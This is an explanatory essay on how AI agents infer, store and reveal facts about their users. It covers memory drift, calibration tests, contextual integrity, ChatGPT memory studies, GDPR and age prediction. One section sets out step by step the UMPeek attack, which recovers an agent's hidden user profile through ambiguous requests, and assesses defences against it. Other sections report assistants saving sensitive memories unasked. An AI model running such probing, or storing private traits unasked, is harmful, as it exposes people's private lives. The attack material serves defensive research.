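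This result measures reliability for whole answers rather than individual claims, and differences between the tasks probably explain part of it. A model that always rated its descriptions of homes as less reliable than its gift ideas would score well even if it couldn't tell a good claim from a bad one. A developer can use self-reports to decide which entries to review first, with a separate threshold for each model, but still needs some outside check on whether the entries are right.

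### How guesses accumulate

Guesses do more harm once an agent stores them. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had 12 models each maintain a memory of a person through eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes and GLM-5.1 with 121.5, and the number rose almost linearly in nine of the models. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their entries per round. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano removed 70% to 82%, which kept their memories short but retained little from one round to the next.

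No model withdrew an inference in response to a later message that contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 recorded in the second round that one person had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept the entry after the seventh round, when the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

The pilot used only two invented people, and its instructions required the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some of the growth came from the instructions. The instructions don't so easily explain why the models failed to withdraw contradicted entries, since removing those was allowed.

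A single remark can lead an assistant to record a lasting trait. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) had a simulated user mention being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms during a chat about something else, such as a dinner menu or setting up a television. Four of the five models tested saved this in their notes at least 99% of the time, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 78% of the time. GPT-6 Luna's note included a standing instruction to use gentle language and avoid making tasks feel overwhelming.

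With such a note in memory, four of the models were 5 to 14 percentage points more likely to leave something important out of answers on unrelated subjects. The answers gave no sign of 75% to 94% of these omissions. But part of the increase came from having any earlier chat in memory. When Cahyono used the same chat without the remark as the baseline, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase. The evidence that models turn a passing remark into a trait is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the trait then affects unrelated answers.

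### When a fact changes and nobody says so

An inference can also be correct when the agent makes it and wrong a year later. For example, an agent might plan an anniversary dinner for a user who has since divorced. People often mention an event and leave others to work out what has changed.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell that a user's preferences have changed when the user never says so. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, without mentioning the change. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which is in the Socratic style she used to prefer.

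Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, with 52.8% of the 4,245 questions right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Li and colleagues made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models had all got wrong without the conversation history. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, all 25 chose the outdated option more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options.

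Forgetting doesn't seem to explain this. Two of the newest models did no better when given only the relevant conversations than when given the full six months. When Li and colleagues added one sentence stating the change, both models improved by 11 to 22 percentage points.

However, a model shouldn't necessarily give up the old preference. A new chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks, asking them to rate their preferences before and after new experiences they had planned. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of six related ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Only 17.5% of events met that threshold, so after most such events an assistant should assume that the person's tastes are much the same. A divorce or a new career would probably change preferences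 more than a typical planned experience, but even then the agent should usually become less sure of the old preference before it adopts a new one.

Another study appears to show that models miss changes people find obvious. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026) describes a paper that tested nine models on 27,720 items. The models caught 2.2% to 13.3% of changes implied by events, while people caught 93.3%. When the user stated the change outright, the models were nearly always right. An AI system writes Barlark and warns that it may be wrong, so these figures need checking against the paper.

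If the scores are accurate, the human score matters most because it shows that the events in that test pointed to an answer. According to Barlark, some models correctly inferred what an event meant in their written reasoning but were no more likely to act on it. Presenting the test as an ordinary conversation raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but also led assistants to override users' explicitly stated preferences. A developer who only tells a model to pay more attention to events may therefore reduce missed inferences but cause the model to override more stated preferences.

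Facts are often easier to update than tastes. Someone who moves house no longer lives at the old address, and someone who sells a car no longer owns it, whereas a new job only makes a different commute more likely. An agent can keep a list of which events affect which profile entries. If Maya mentions a job in another city, her agent should mark her address, parking zone and dentist as needing a check. It can search for evidence of a move first, and ask her only when a task depends on the answer.

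A profile entry that is labeled as outdated can still cause mistakes. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested this with conversations that mentioned an old preference and made clear that it was historical. Moving the mention closer to the question raised a small Qwen model's share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers with the mention in either position. An agent that runs on a small model should therefore keep records of former addresses and sold cars in a separate history, and show them to the model only when a task concerns the past.

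### Waiting for contrary evidence to build up

An agent that replaced a belief at the first contrary sign would also make mistakes, since one order of tea doesn't mean that someone has given up coffee. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, describe a memory system that can hold a new idea as a hypothesis until more evidence arrives. It stores each belief about the user as a fact or a hypothesis, with a weight w between 0 and 1 and a link to the original conversation. For each new message it retrieves the most relevant beliefs and calculates how surprising the message is:

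S = ρ × [λ × d₁ + (1 − λ) × d₂]

Here d₁ is how far the message differs in meaning from the retrieved beliefs, d₂ is how strongly it contradicts them, and λ sets the balance between the two. The factor ρ measures how reliable the search was. It is high when one belief matches the message much better than the others, and low when several match about equally well. The system then does one of three things:

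- **S is at most 0.2.** The message fits what the system already believes. A supported belief's weight rises from w to w + η(1 − w), where η is the strength of the support.
- **S is above 0.2 but at most 0.6.** The message is ambiguous, so the system stores a new hypothesis with a weight between 0.50 and 0.70.
- **S is above 0.6.** The message contradicts a belief. The system adds a new fact with a weight of 0.85 and reduces the old belief's weight, by more if the contradiction is severe.

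A hypothesis loses weight while nothing supports it, and the system treats it as a fact once its weight reaches 0.80. Suppose the system starts with a weight of 0.55 on the hypothesis that someone now prefers tea, and each later message that supports it has a strength of 0.3. Three such messages raise the weight to 0.685, 0.78 and then 0.85, so the system treats the hypothesis as a fact after the third.

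On LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations, GPT-4.1 answered 85.06% correctly with PreCoMem, a small gain over the 84.04% it answered correctly with the next best memory system. Zhong, Liu and colleagues also report that PreCoMem followed gradual changes without overreacting to noise on a test they designed to measure this.

This design would need several changes before an assistant agent could use it. The weight is a score for how much support a belief has had, not a tested probability. It rises with every supporting message, even when the messages all have the same cause, so enough photographs from a son's golf tournaments could push "likes golf" close to 1.

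Duplicate entries cause a less obvious problem with the formula for ρ. If the profile contains several nearly identical entries about Maya's address, a message about her move will match all of them equally well. ρ then falls towards zero and S falls with it, so the system treats the news as consistent with the existing profile. A developer can prevent this by merging duplicates before calculating ρ.

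PreCoMem also ignores coverage. Most unsupported hypotheses fade as messages go by, whether or not those messages would have mentioned the subject, and established facts don't fade at all. A missing electricity bill should make the agent less confident about Maya's address, but 50 messages about recipes shouldn't change its confidence.

Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkFlow*, describe a system that compresses conversations into ten vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of storing sentences about the user. The system adjusts the vectors according to how well they predict what the user says next. They argue that written summaries lose subtle patterns of behaviour and emotion, and they report better results than text-based systems on tests of personalised conversation.

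That may help an assistant find the right tone. But nobody can find "has a car" in the vectors, trace it to an insurance bill, or delete it. If ThinkFlow were wrong about Maya's car, she could only tell it so and see whether later answers improved. For facts that an agent acts on, being able to read and correct an entry is worth some loss of subtlety.

### What to store with each inference

Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. When an agent infers a fact from something missing, such as a bill that never arrived, it has no record to link to, so it also has to store where it looked and what it could not see.

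The table gives two entries from Maya's inferred profile, with illustrative figures.

| Field | Inferred from traces | Inferred from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Maya lives in the Alder Street flat | Maya has no account at the named bank |
| Evidence | 14 monthly electricity bills in her name, and regular parcels | No statement, transfer or login in the record, and one unsolicited email |
| Coverage | One mailbox, 24 months | One mailbox and one card, 24 months; no paper post, banking apps or other mailboxes |
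| Confidence | 97% | 98%, compared with 96% from the base rate alone |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
| Expiry | When a monthly bill is two weeks late, or at any sign of a move | After 12 months, or when a new item mentions the bank |

Recording the base rate next to the confidence shows that nearly all of the agent's 98% comes from how few people use that bank. Without the base rate, a reader could assume the figure came from a thorough search.

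Confidence should also fall as an entry gets older. If one in ten comparable people moves each year and no new evidence arrives, 97% confidence in an address becomes 0.97 × 0.9, or 87%, after a year and 79% after two. The expiry date should prompt the agent to search again. If the agent deleted the entry instead, it would lose the evidence from 14 months of bills and might ask Maya something it could have found out for itself.

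The agent should keep a separate list of what its principal, Maya, has said and let that list override the inferred profile. Suppose the agent infers from a garage invoice that she has a car, but the invoice was for her sister's car. If Maya says she has no car, the agent should withdraw the inference and store her denial with its date. Without the stored denial, the agent could find the invoice again in its next search and draw the same wrong conclusion.

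A principal's statement overrides every inference based on earlier evidence, but later events can make it out of date. Suppose Maya tells her agent in January that she lives in Alder Street, and in June the electricity bills stop and a removal company sends an invoice. The agent should ask her whether she has moved before it changes the address or sends any more parcels to Alder Street.

An agent should never use one inference as evidence for another. Suppose an agent inferred from the Oakland man's patio table and motorcycle that he had a house with a garage, used the house as evidence that he had a car, and then used the car as further evidence of the house. The two inferences would seem to confirm each other, but the only evidence for either would be the table and the motorcycle.

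The agent can still reason from the house to the car, as long as it carries the uncertainty forward and cites the original items. Say there is a 70% chance that he has such a house, and that 90% of people with one have a car, compared with 60% of everyone else. The chance that he has a car is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

An agent that treated the house as a fact would have estimated 90%. If the table turns out to be a neighbour's, software can follow the links and recalculate both entries.

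### Testing whether the confidence can be trusted

A stored confidence of 98% is useful only if about 98% of such entries are true. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this on real people for inferences from silence, such as "Maya has no car", so their error rate is unknown. CROWN-QA tests reasoning about documents with known coverage, and the people in MirageBench are invented. Eighteen real people tested the general user model built by Shaikh and colleagues, but they judged a mixture of propositions, and the results don't separate inferences from silence.

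A developer could measure how often inferred profiles are wrong by recruiting volunteers who let the agent read their records. Each volunteer answers a questionnaire about whether they own a car, where they live and which banks they use. They should do this before seeing any of the agent's conclusions, because people may agree too readily with a plausible sentence about themselves. The agent then answers the same questions, giving its confidence in each answer, and the developer compares the two sets of answers.

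This invented example has 400 inferences:

| Confidence stated by the agent | All inferences that were true | From traces | From silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 (60%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| 80% | 80 of 100 (80%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| 95% | 190 of 200 (95%) | 149 of 150 (99%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |

The agent is too cautious about what it infers from traces and too confident about what it infers from silence, though the results look perfect when the two are combined. When it is 95% sure that something is absent, it is wrong 18% of the time instead of the expected 5%. Its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.07 for traces and 0.22 for silence, which is not much better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to everything.

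The developer could correct this by having the agent report about 82% whenever it would have inferred something from silence with 95% confidence. With only 50 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%, so the correction needs checking on new volunteers. The figure is even less certain if the 50 inferences come from ten people. Someone whose partner handles all the paperwork could account for five mistakes, so the number of people matters more than the number of inferences.

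The choice of questions can also make an agent look better than it is. An agent that always answered "no" when asked whether a volunteer had an account at a small bank would nearly always be right, without ever opening the mailbox. The test should therefore include many cars and accounts that the volunteers do have, and the developer should report separately how often the agent said they didn't exist. If 100 volunteers own cars and the agent concludes that 12 of them don't, its error rate for car owners is 12%, which is the rate that matters to an owner who wants a parking permit.

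A developer can test whether an agent accounts for missing records by hiding some of them. The developer picks volunteers who own cars, removes the mailbox that receives their car insurance bills, and tells the agent that there is a second mailbox it can't read. The agent should be less certain that the volunteer owns a car than it was with both mailboxes, but it shouldn't conclude that there is no car. If it answers "no car" with 95% confidence, it has mistaken missing records for evidence that the volunteer doesn't own one.

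## What the agent may infer, keep and reveal

An agent could pass all of these tests and still harm its principal, because it may correctly infer something the principal never wanted anyone to infer. Suppose Maya lets her agent read her mail, calendar and card payments so that it can book travel and keep track of subscriptions. Her calendar has an appointment at the same clinic every four weeks, an emailed receipt lists folic acid, and her monthly wine order stopped in September. She shared these details willingly, and few of them would trouble her on their own, but together they suggest that she is pregnant, which she may not have told her employer or her mother.

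Agreeing to share the items is different from agreeing to let the agent draw a conclusion from them. Maya can decide whether she minds the agent reading a wine receipt, but she can't decide whether she minds a conclusion that depends on several items and on what a language model has learned about other people, because she doesn't know that anyone could draw it.

### Silence is hard to hide

A principal can keep a purchase private by deleting the receipt or paying in cash, but they can't hide the absence of purchases this way. Someone who doesn't drink would have to start buying wine to conceal it. A calendar with no partner in it may suggest that a person is single, or that they keep a relationship out of sight. The lack of any bank account may suggest that they are new to the country, or that someone else controls their money. An absence is especially revealing when it has a starting date.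 If a regular wine order stops in September, that suggests something happened around then, whereas two years without an order suggests a habit.

Agents will often misread these gaps in the records too. Suppose 3% of people like the principal are recovering from a drinking problem, and 80% of that group and 20% of everyone else have no alcohol in their records. Finding no alcohol then raises the chance of a past drinking problem from 3% to only 11%. An agent that recorded such a problem whenever it found no alcohol would be wrong nearly nine times out of ten. If an insurer saw a wrong entry, it could do as much damage as a right one.

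A more complete record of a person's activity makes inferences from what is missing more reliable and, for the same reason, more intrusive. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes Computer History, an optional OpenAI feature announced in the summer of 2026, which lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. With that record, an agent could be much surer that someone has no account at a certain bank or has stopped visiting a dating site.

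### Contextual integrity

The theory of *contextual integrity*, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains how sharing a fact can do harm even if the fact was never secret. It holds that information should be shared according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who describes a symptom to a doctor expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but not the patient's employer, so telling the employer would break those norms.

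Flemings, Yi and colleagues, in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, describe each flow by five features. For Maya's pharmacy receipt they would be:

- **Data type:** a purchase of folic acid
- **Data subject:** Maya
- **Sender:** the pharmacy
- **Recipient:** Maya
- **Transmission principle**, meaning the purpose or condition of sharing: proof of purchase

If an agent mentioned the purchase to an airline while booking a flight, the data type and the subject would stay the same, but the other three would change.

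The theory is hard to apply to inferences because they have no original sender. The pharmacy never told anyone that Maya was pregnant, so no norms are attached to that conclusion. A cautious agent could apply the strictest norms attached to any of its sources and also consider what kind of fact it has inferred. A pregnancy inferred from a wine order is still health information, so the agent should handle it as if it had come from Maya's doctor.

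The norms can also rule out drawing the conclusion at all. Maya connected her mailbox so that the agent could book travel. Inferring whether she is pregnant would help with that only in unusual cases, such as a long flight on an airline that restricts travel late in pregnancy.

### What ChatGPT kept about its users

Two studies show what an assistant stores when its developer leaves most of the choice to the software. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed chat histories donated by 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained them from OpenAI. The histories contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the users.

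| Finding | Result | How Dash and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved without a request | 96% of memories | The user's message contained no phrase such as "remember" or "note that" |
| Contains personal data | 28% of memories | GPT-4o applied definitions from EU law |
| Contains psychological information | 52% of memories | GPT-4o looked for desires, emotions, beliefs and other mental states |
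| Grounded in what the user said | 84% | Overlap between the memory's words and the user's whole history |

The 28% figure probably underestimates how many memories are personal data under EU law, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. A memory about the user of a named account nearly always qualifies. GPT-4o apparently applied a narrower definition, and its labels matched those of the human annotators only 74% of the time. Many of the memories counted in the 52% are less intimate than that figure suggests. Nearly three-quarters of them recorded a "desire", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, but some were as personal as a fear of failure in career decisions.

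More worryingly, 7% of memories contained what EU law calls *special categories* of data, which include health, religion, ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation. More than half of participants (54%) had at least one such memory. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store this kind of sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

Word overlap is a weak test of whether a memory is faithful. A memory can reuse someone's words but misstate what they meant, and the history used for comparison included earlier memories, so one mistake could help the next one pass. Dash and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge the meaning. It classed 77% of the memories as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14% as following logically, and 9% as having weak support or none. In one of the weak cases, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user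 liked Nirvana. Some of the 9% may have been well founded, because GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded.

Users may not want an agent to remember something about them, even if it is accurate. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword questions before the user sends them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis, which anyone might make. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. This method works for chats but not for records such as card payments, which users can't reword.

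The later study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found that ChatGPT had saved 95.36% of them without an explicit request, almost the same share as in the first study.

They also report that 41% of the memories disclosed health information. This is hard to accept, because 82% of the memories got the lowest score on their own risk scale, which means an entry contains no personal health data. The figures probably conflict because 62% of the supposed health disclosures were in a category for age, gender and occupation. Without that category, the share of memories that disclosed health information falls to 15.5%.

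Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT's memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, and their examples, with details changed for privacy, show this happening. A question about a cough can become an entry stating that the user has a persistent cough. They also claim that memory retains a disproportionate share of the riskiest disclosures, but the totals don't support this. High-risk and extreme-risk entries made up 3.63% of memories, compared with 3.62% of conversations. Symptoms accounted for 4% of the health disclosures in memory and 16% of those in conversations.

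Both studies describe an older design, in which ChatGPT kept a list of separate memories. By September 2026 OpenAI had made a memory summary the default. Users no longer see individual entries unless they switch back, and Zaman and Hoque found none in the data users can export. A summary may be more pleasant to read, but it is harder for users to find and delete one wrong line, and for researchers to repeat either study.

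### How an agent's choices reveal its profile

Hiding the inferred profile doesn't keep it private if the agent acts on it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, built an attack called UMPeek to show this. The attacker is somebody the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a supplier or a colleague of its principal. The attacker can't see the profile and never asks about it, but sends ordinary requests and watches what the agent chooses:

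1. The attacker makes a request that leaves something open, such as asking for a restaurant without mentioning diet.
2. If the agent picks vegetarian places, UMPeek forms the hypothesis that the principal is vegetarian.
3. It repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice again.
4. It moves to another task that leaves diet open, such as ordering catering. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis and a meat-heavy one contradicts it.
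5. It keeps only the claims that some visible choice supports and none contradicts.

Li and colleagues tested the UMPeek attack on 48,969 interactions, using four benchmarks and three memory systems, and allowed up to 16 follow-up requests each time. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the attacker's claims that are right with the share of the profile recovered. UMPeek scored 0.619, while the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100.

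Choosing the follow-ups well mattered most. On a smaller, balanced sample, the text of the agent's first reply scored only 0.003, and a fixed list of about 15 follow-ups scored 0.281. UMPeek scored 0.651 with about the same number. More than a third of its claims were still wrong, so a stranger's conclusions could harm a principal whether true or false.

The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With at most three requests, UMPeek averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the next best attack. So the leak isn't limited to research software. But these results don't measure how exposed real people are, because the histories were synthetic and Li and colleagues tested only 20 facts per service, after confirming that the service had retained each one.

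Checking each reply for private information before the agent sends it gave limited protection. With one check in place, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much after 16 follow-ups as it did with no defence, and with another check it recovered about 90% as much. A stricter defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without the profile, and began withholding choices once the differences had added up. It cut the average score to 0.187, but no setting both stopped the attack and matched the agent's undefended performance. A vegetarian menu gives the principal the dinner they want but also reveals their diet, so a defence can't hide the diet without affecting the menu.

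UMPeek ignores omissions, so it wouldn't detect that an agent never orders wine, though a regular host might notice. Maya's agent could also reveal what it inferred from silence by being too helpful. If it replied to the email about the locked account by saying that Maya doesn't bank there, it would confirm to a possible criminal that somebody reads her mailbox and help them narrow down where she does bank.

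An agent dealing with outsiders should therefore load only the profile entries that the task needs. To answer a caterer's questions, it needs to know Maya's diet, but her address history and health should not influence the answers. The answers will still reveal her diet, but the caterer has to know it.

### Learning from what the principal has allowed before

When a third party asks the agent directly for a fact, the agent could ask the principal for approval every time, but Flemings and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions cause *privacy fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Their system, ARIEL, tries to infer from the principal's earlier decisions whether to share the fact.

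ARIEL describes each request by the five features of contextual integrity and finds past requests that differ from the new one in at most one of them. A language model has already ranked the features' possible values for that principal, for example from harmless to highly sensitive data, or from trusted to untrusted recipients. ARIEL applies fixed rules to these rankings. If the principal let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. If the principal refused to give a hospital part of the number, ARIEL infers that the hospital may not have all of it. When several past decisions apply, ARIEL follows the majority. If none applies or they are evenly split, it asks the principal.

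Flemings and colleagues tested this on surveys in which 500 people judged data-sharing scenarios about smart-home assistants and 302 judged scenarios about student records. The system used 60 of each person's answers to predict ten more. With GPT-5 on the student records, its F1 score for requests the person would approve was 84.8%, compared with 74.4% when GPT-5 judged directly from the same past answers and could leave a request undecided.

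Much of that gain came from leaving hard cases to the person. ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests about student records, while GPT-5 working directly decided 2,961. On the requests ARIEL decided, GPT-5 without the option to abstain scored 82.0%, so the rules themselves added about three points. ARIEL's main strength is identifying requests it can't settle, but it therefore asks the person a lot of questions. With GPT-5, it would have referred 24% of the smart-home requests and 47% of the student-record requests to the person.

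General norms were a poor substitute for a person's own past decisions. On the smart-home survey, GPT-5 scored 27.1% on approvals when it relied on its own sense of what people find acceptable, and 79.0% when it saw the individual's past answers. An agent can therefore use contextual integrity to identify which features of a request to compare, but people differ too much for one set of norms to determine the answer.

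People are also inconsistent. One participant refused to share bank details for transactions, then approved sharing them with the same recipient for no stated purpose. ARIEL can't detect when someone's preferences have changed, and it relies on another part of the system to check who is asking first. Using it on the email about Maya's locked account before that check would be unsafe.

Inferred facts also need stricter rules than ARIEL's. When Maya lets her agent tell a restaurant about her diet, she knows what the restaurant will learn. But if the agent has inferred that she is pregnant and she doesn't know it has, she hasn't decided whether to share that, even if a model would rank it beside other dietary information. An agent should share an inferred fact only if its principal has seen it and approved that kind of sharing.

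### The law on inferences in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person whether that person supplied it or a computer inferred it. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a paper on AI memory, the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) point to two of its provisions. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and kept up to date, and Article 16 gives people a right to have mistakes corrected. In their example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant concludes that the user is no longer allergic. That conclusion is inaccurate personal data under the GDPR, and it could also make the user ill.

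The meaning of accuracy is less obvious for a probability. If Maya owns a car, an entry that reads "no car" is plainly false, but one that gives her a 29% chance of owning a car isn't. Storing the confidence, the evidence and the date should therefore help a developer comply, though the developer still has to make the estimate carefully.

The GDPR bars companies from processing data in the special categories unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone could deduce from ordinary data. The case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), concerned a Lithuanian law that made certain people in public life declare their private interests for publication online, including details of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. A partner's name can reveal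 a person's sexual orientation.

The court ruled that publishing data liable to indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data. The law firm Wiggin explains that the court thought a narrower reading would distinguish between types of sensitive data in a way that didn't fit the GDPR as a whole. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, says the court left the Lithuanian court to decide whether the particular data in the case qualified.

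A broad reading of the ruling could make nearly every mailbox special-category data, since most name a partner, a clinic or a place of worship. But the ruling concerned publication and a one-step inference from a partner's name. It doesn't settle how the law would treat an 11% chance of a past drinking problem, inferred from a lack of wine receipts. A developer would be prudent to treat a sensitive conclusion as special-category data once the agent writes it down, even if the evidence is ordinary or consists only of missing records.

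California's law is more explicit about inferences. The California Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, as Loomba and Leong note. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, lists the rights that companies covered by the act must provide, including the rights to know what a company has collected, to correct or delete it, and to limit the use and disclosure of sensitive information. If Maya lived in California, she could ask a covered company to correct or delete its inference that she has no car, just as she could with a mistyped address.

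The EU may soon amend the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. One proposal would have changed the definition of personal data, which could have affected what counts as information about Maya. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had dropped that change by April 2026, according to a Council note. On October 21, the Council agreed its full position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the present rules remain in force for now.

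*The Digital Omnibus and AI*, from ztfr.eu, describes two changes for AI that are also in the proposals. One would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI systems on the basis of their "legitimate interests", which doesn't require consent. The other would add an exception for special-category data that ends up in training sets. That exception wouldn't obviously cover an inferred religion in a principal's profile, which isn't stray training data. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* that the member states' position creates massive loopholes for AI companies.

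### Age prediction: correcting a guess with more data

Correcting an inference can be a burden even for someone with a legal right to do it. ChatGPT already infers whether its users are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, updated in November 2026, the system may consider the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If it predicts that an eligible user may be a minor, it switches on a version for teenagers that limits some content and features. It can do this even if the user has given an adult date of birth or the account previously had the adult version.

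An adult whose age the system gets wrong can prove it through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimate of age, and stops running predictions on the account. The user thus has to supply more exact information to correct a vague guess. Users who don't want their age predicted at all can verify it in advance if their account is eligible. Otherwise, they can email an objection.

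OpenAI admits that the prediction isn't perfect, but its help page gives no error rate. To see why the rate matters, suppose hypothetically that 50 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the system flags 80% of the minors and 3% of the adults. It would flag 40 minors and about 28 adults, so roughly four in ten of the people it asked for a selfie or a passport would be adults.

Most of these people don't have to verify their age and can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage protections on. But OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that users in Italy must do so to comply with the law, and that OpenAI may restrict or deactivate their accounts if they miss the deadline.

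OpenAI has a good reason to let this inference override what people say about themselves, since a 14-year-old who wants the adult version has a reason to enter a false date. Maya has no comparable reason to invent a car, so the agent should take her word for it. Asking her for a photograph of the registration document would add another sensitive file to the record for a $30 permit.

### Ask, infer, keep or refuse

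A developer has roughly four ways to handle an unstated fact, and can choose a different one for each kind of fact.

| Choice | What it costs the principal | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Time, and attention that wears out | Only what the principal answers |
| Infer when a task needs it | Delay, and conclusions that may vary from one day to the next | The evidence during the task, and the conclusion for as long as the agent keeps it |
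| Keep a standing profile | The work of checking and correcting it | Every entry at once if the profile leaks, and some of them through the agent's choices |
| Refuse the category | Worse help when the category matters | Least, if the refusal covers conclusions as well as stored facts |

Inferring facts on demand keeps the agent from accumulating conclusions nobody needed. Each search also uses current evidence, so the agent is less likely to rely on an old address after the principal moves. This approach suits the searches for Maya's car and bank account, since neither requires a profile prepared in advance. It protects the principal less than it might seem to, though, because the record is still there and the agent can draw the same conclusion again later.

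The drawback is that Maya can't inspect a conclusion that exists for only a few seconds. If the agent acts on one, it should keep a short note of what it concluded and why until she has had a reasonable chance to object. She can read a standing profile whenever she likes. A profile also lets the agent help without being asked, for example by reminding her that her insurance is about to lapse. It makes most sense for stable, dull facts that many tasks use, such as a home address.

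Excluding a category of personal information takes more than a rule about conversation topics. According to Axios, Meta says it does not use conversations about health, politics, religion and certain other topics to personalise advertisements. Such a rule may not stop a system from inferring someone's religion from where they buy meat. The rule has to cover both the inference and its effects. For example, an agent that never records a pregnancy but suddenly recommends only alcohol-free restaurants has still acted on the inference.

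The refusal must also look the same for everyone. If an agent says "nothing recorded" when asked about most people's health but "I can't discuss that" for a few, the second answer reveals that there is something to discuss.

An agent can still accept facts that its principal volunteers. An agent that ignored all health information would eventually book a seafood restaurant for someone with a shellfish allergy. An agent can store an allergy that the principal has asked it to remember, and still decline to infer one from a pharmacy receipt. If a task depends on a sensitive fact that the principal hasn't stated, the agent should ask in a way that doesn't reveal a guess. Before booking dinner, Maya's agent can ask whether she would like to avoid anything. Asking "Should I leave out the wine pairing, since you may be pregnant?" would reveal the agent's guess to her, and to anyone else who saw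 the question in a notification on her phone.

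## Checking what a requested action takes for granted

An inferred profile matters most when Maya asks for something that doesn't fit it. To notice the mismatch, her agent has to know what must be true for the request to make sense. For example, if it has inferred that she has no car, it will see a conflict in her request to renew a parking permit only if it realizes that the renewal requires a car.

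### Listing an action's preconditions

Programmers often write preconditions down so that software can check them before it acts. *StateMirror* (2026), a paper on agents that write code, does this with predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of the computer at a given moment, such as "this file exists". If φ(a) is the set of predicates that an action a requires, and s is the current state, the false ones are

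H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s}

The paper classes the action as a hallucinated tool call if H contains anything at all.

*Prefix Executability* (2026) applies a similar check to whole plans. Before the agent acts, a verifier rejects any plan that uses information about the user before collecting it, relies on a value that no earlier step has produced, or changes an object that doesn't exist. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) gives each tool a list of the things an agent must identify before running it. For example, an agent must identify the particular event before running a tool that cancels calendar events, and a title that it hasn't matched to an event isn't enough.

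These checks miss most preconditions about the principal because they start from the tool. The council's form will require a number plate and a payment card, but no tool description includes "Maya has a car", because its writer assumed only drivers would use the tool. The agent has to find such preconditions itself, and it can start with the wording of the request. "My car" and "the permit" presuppose that the car and the permit exist. Verbs such as "renew", "close", "cancel" and "return" presuppose an earlier event, since nobody can renew a permit they never had. The form also requires details that Maya didn't mention, such as an address in the zone.

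| Precondition of the renewal | Whom it concerns | Where the agent can look |
|---|---|---|
| Maya has a car | Maya | Insurance, fuel and garage payments, and last year's permit |
| She has a permit, and only one | Maya and the council | The council's emails or its permit website |
| The number plate on it is still right | Maya | The old permit, and messages about buying or selling a car |
| She lives in the parking zone | Maya | The electricity bills for Alder Street |
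| Nobody has renewed it already | The council | Recent card payments to the council |
| The card will work | The card issuer | The expiry date |

### Presupposition and accommodation

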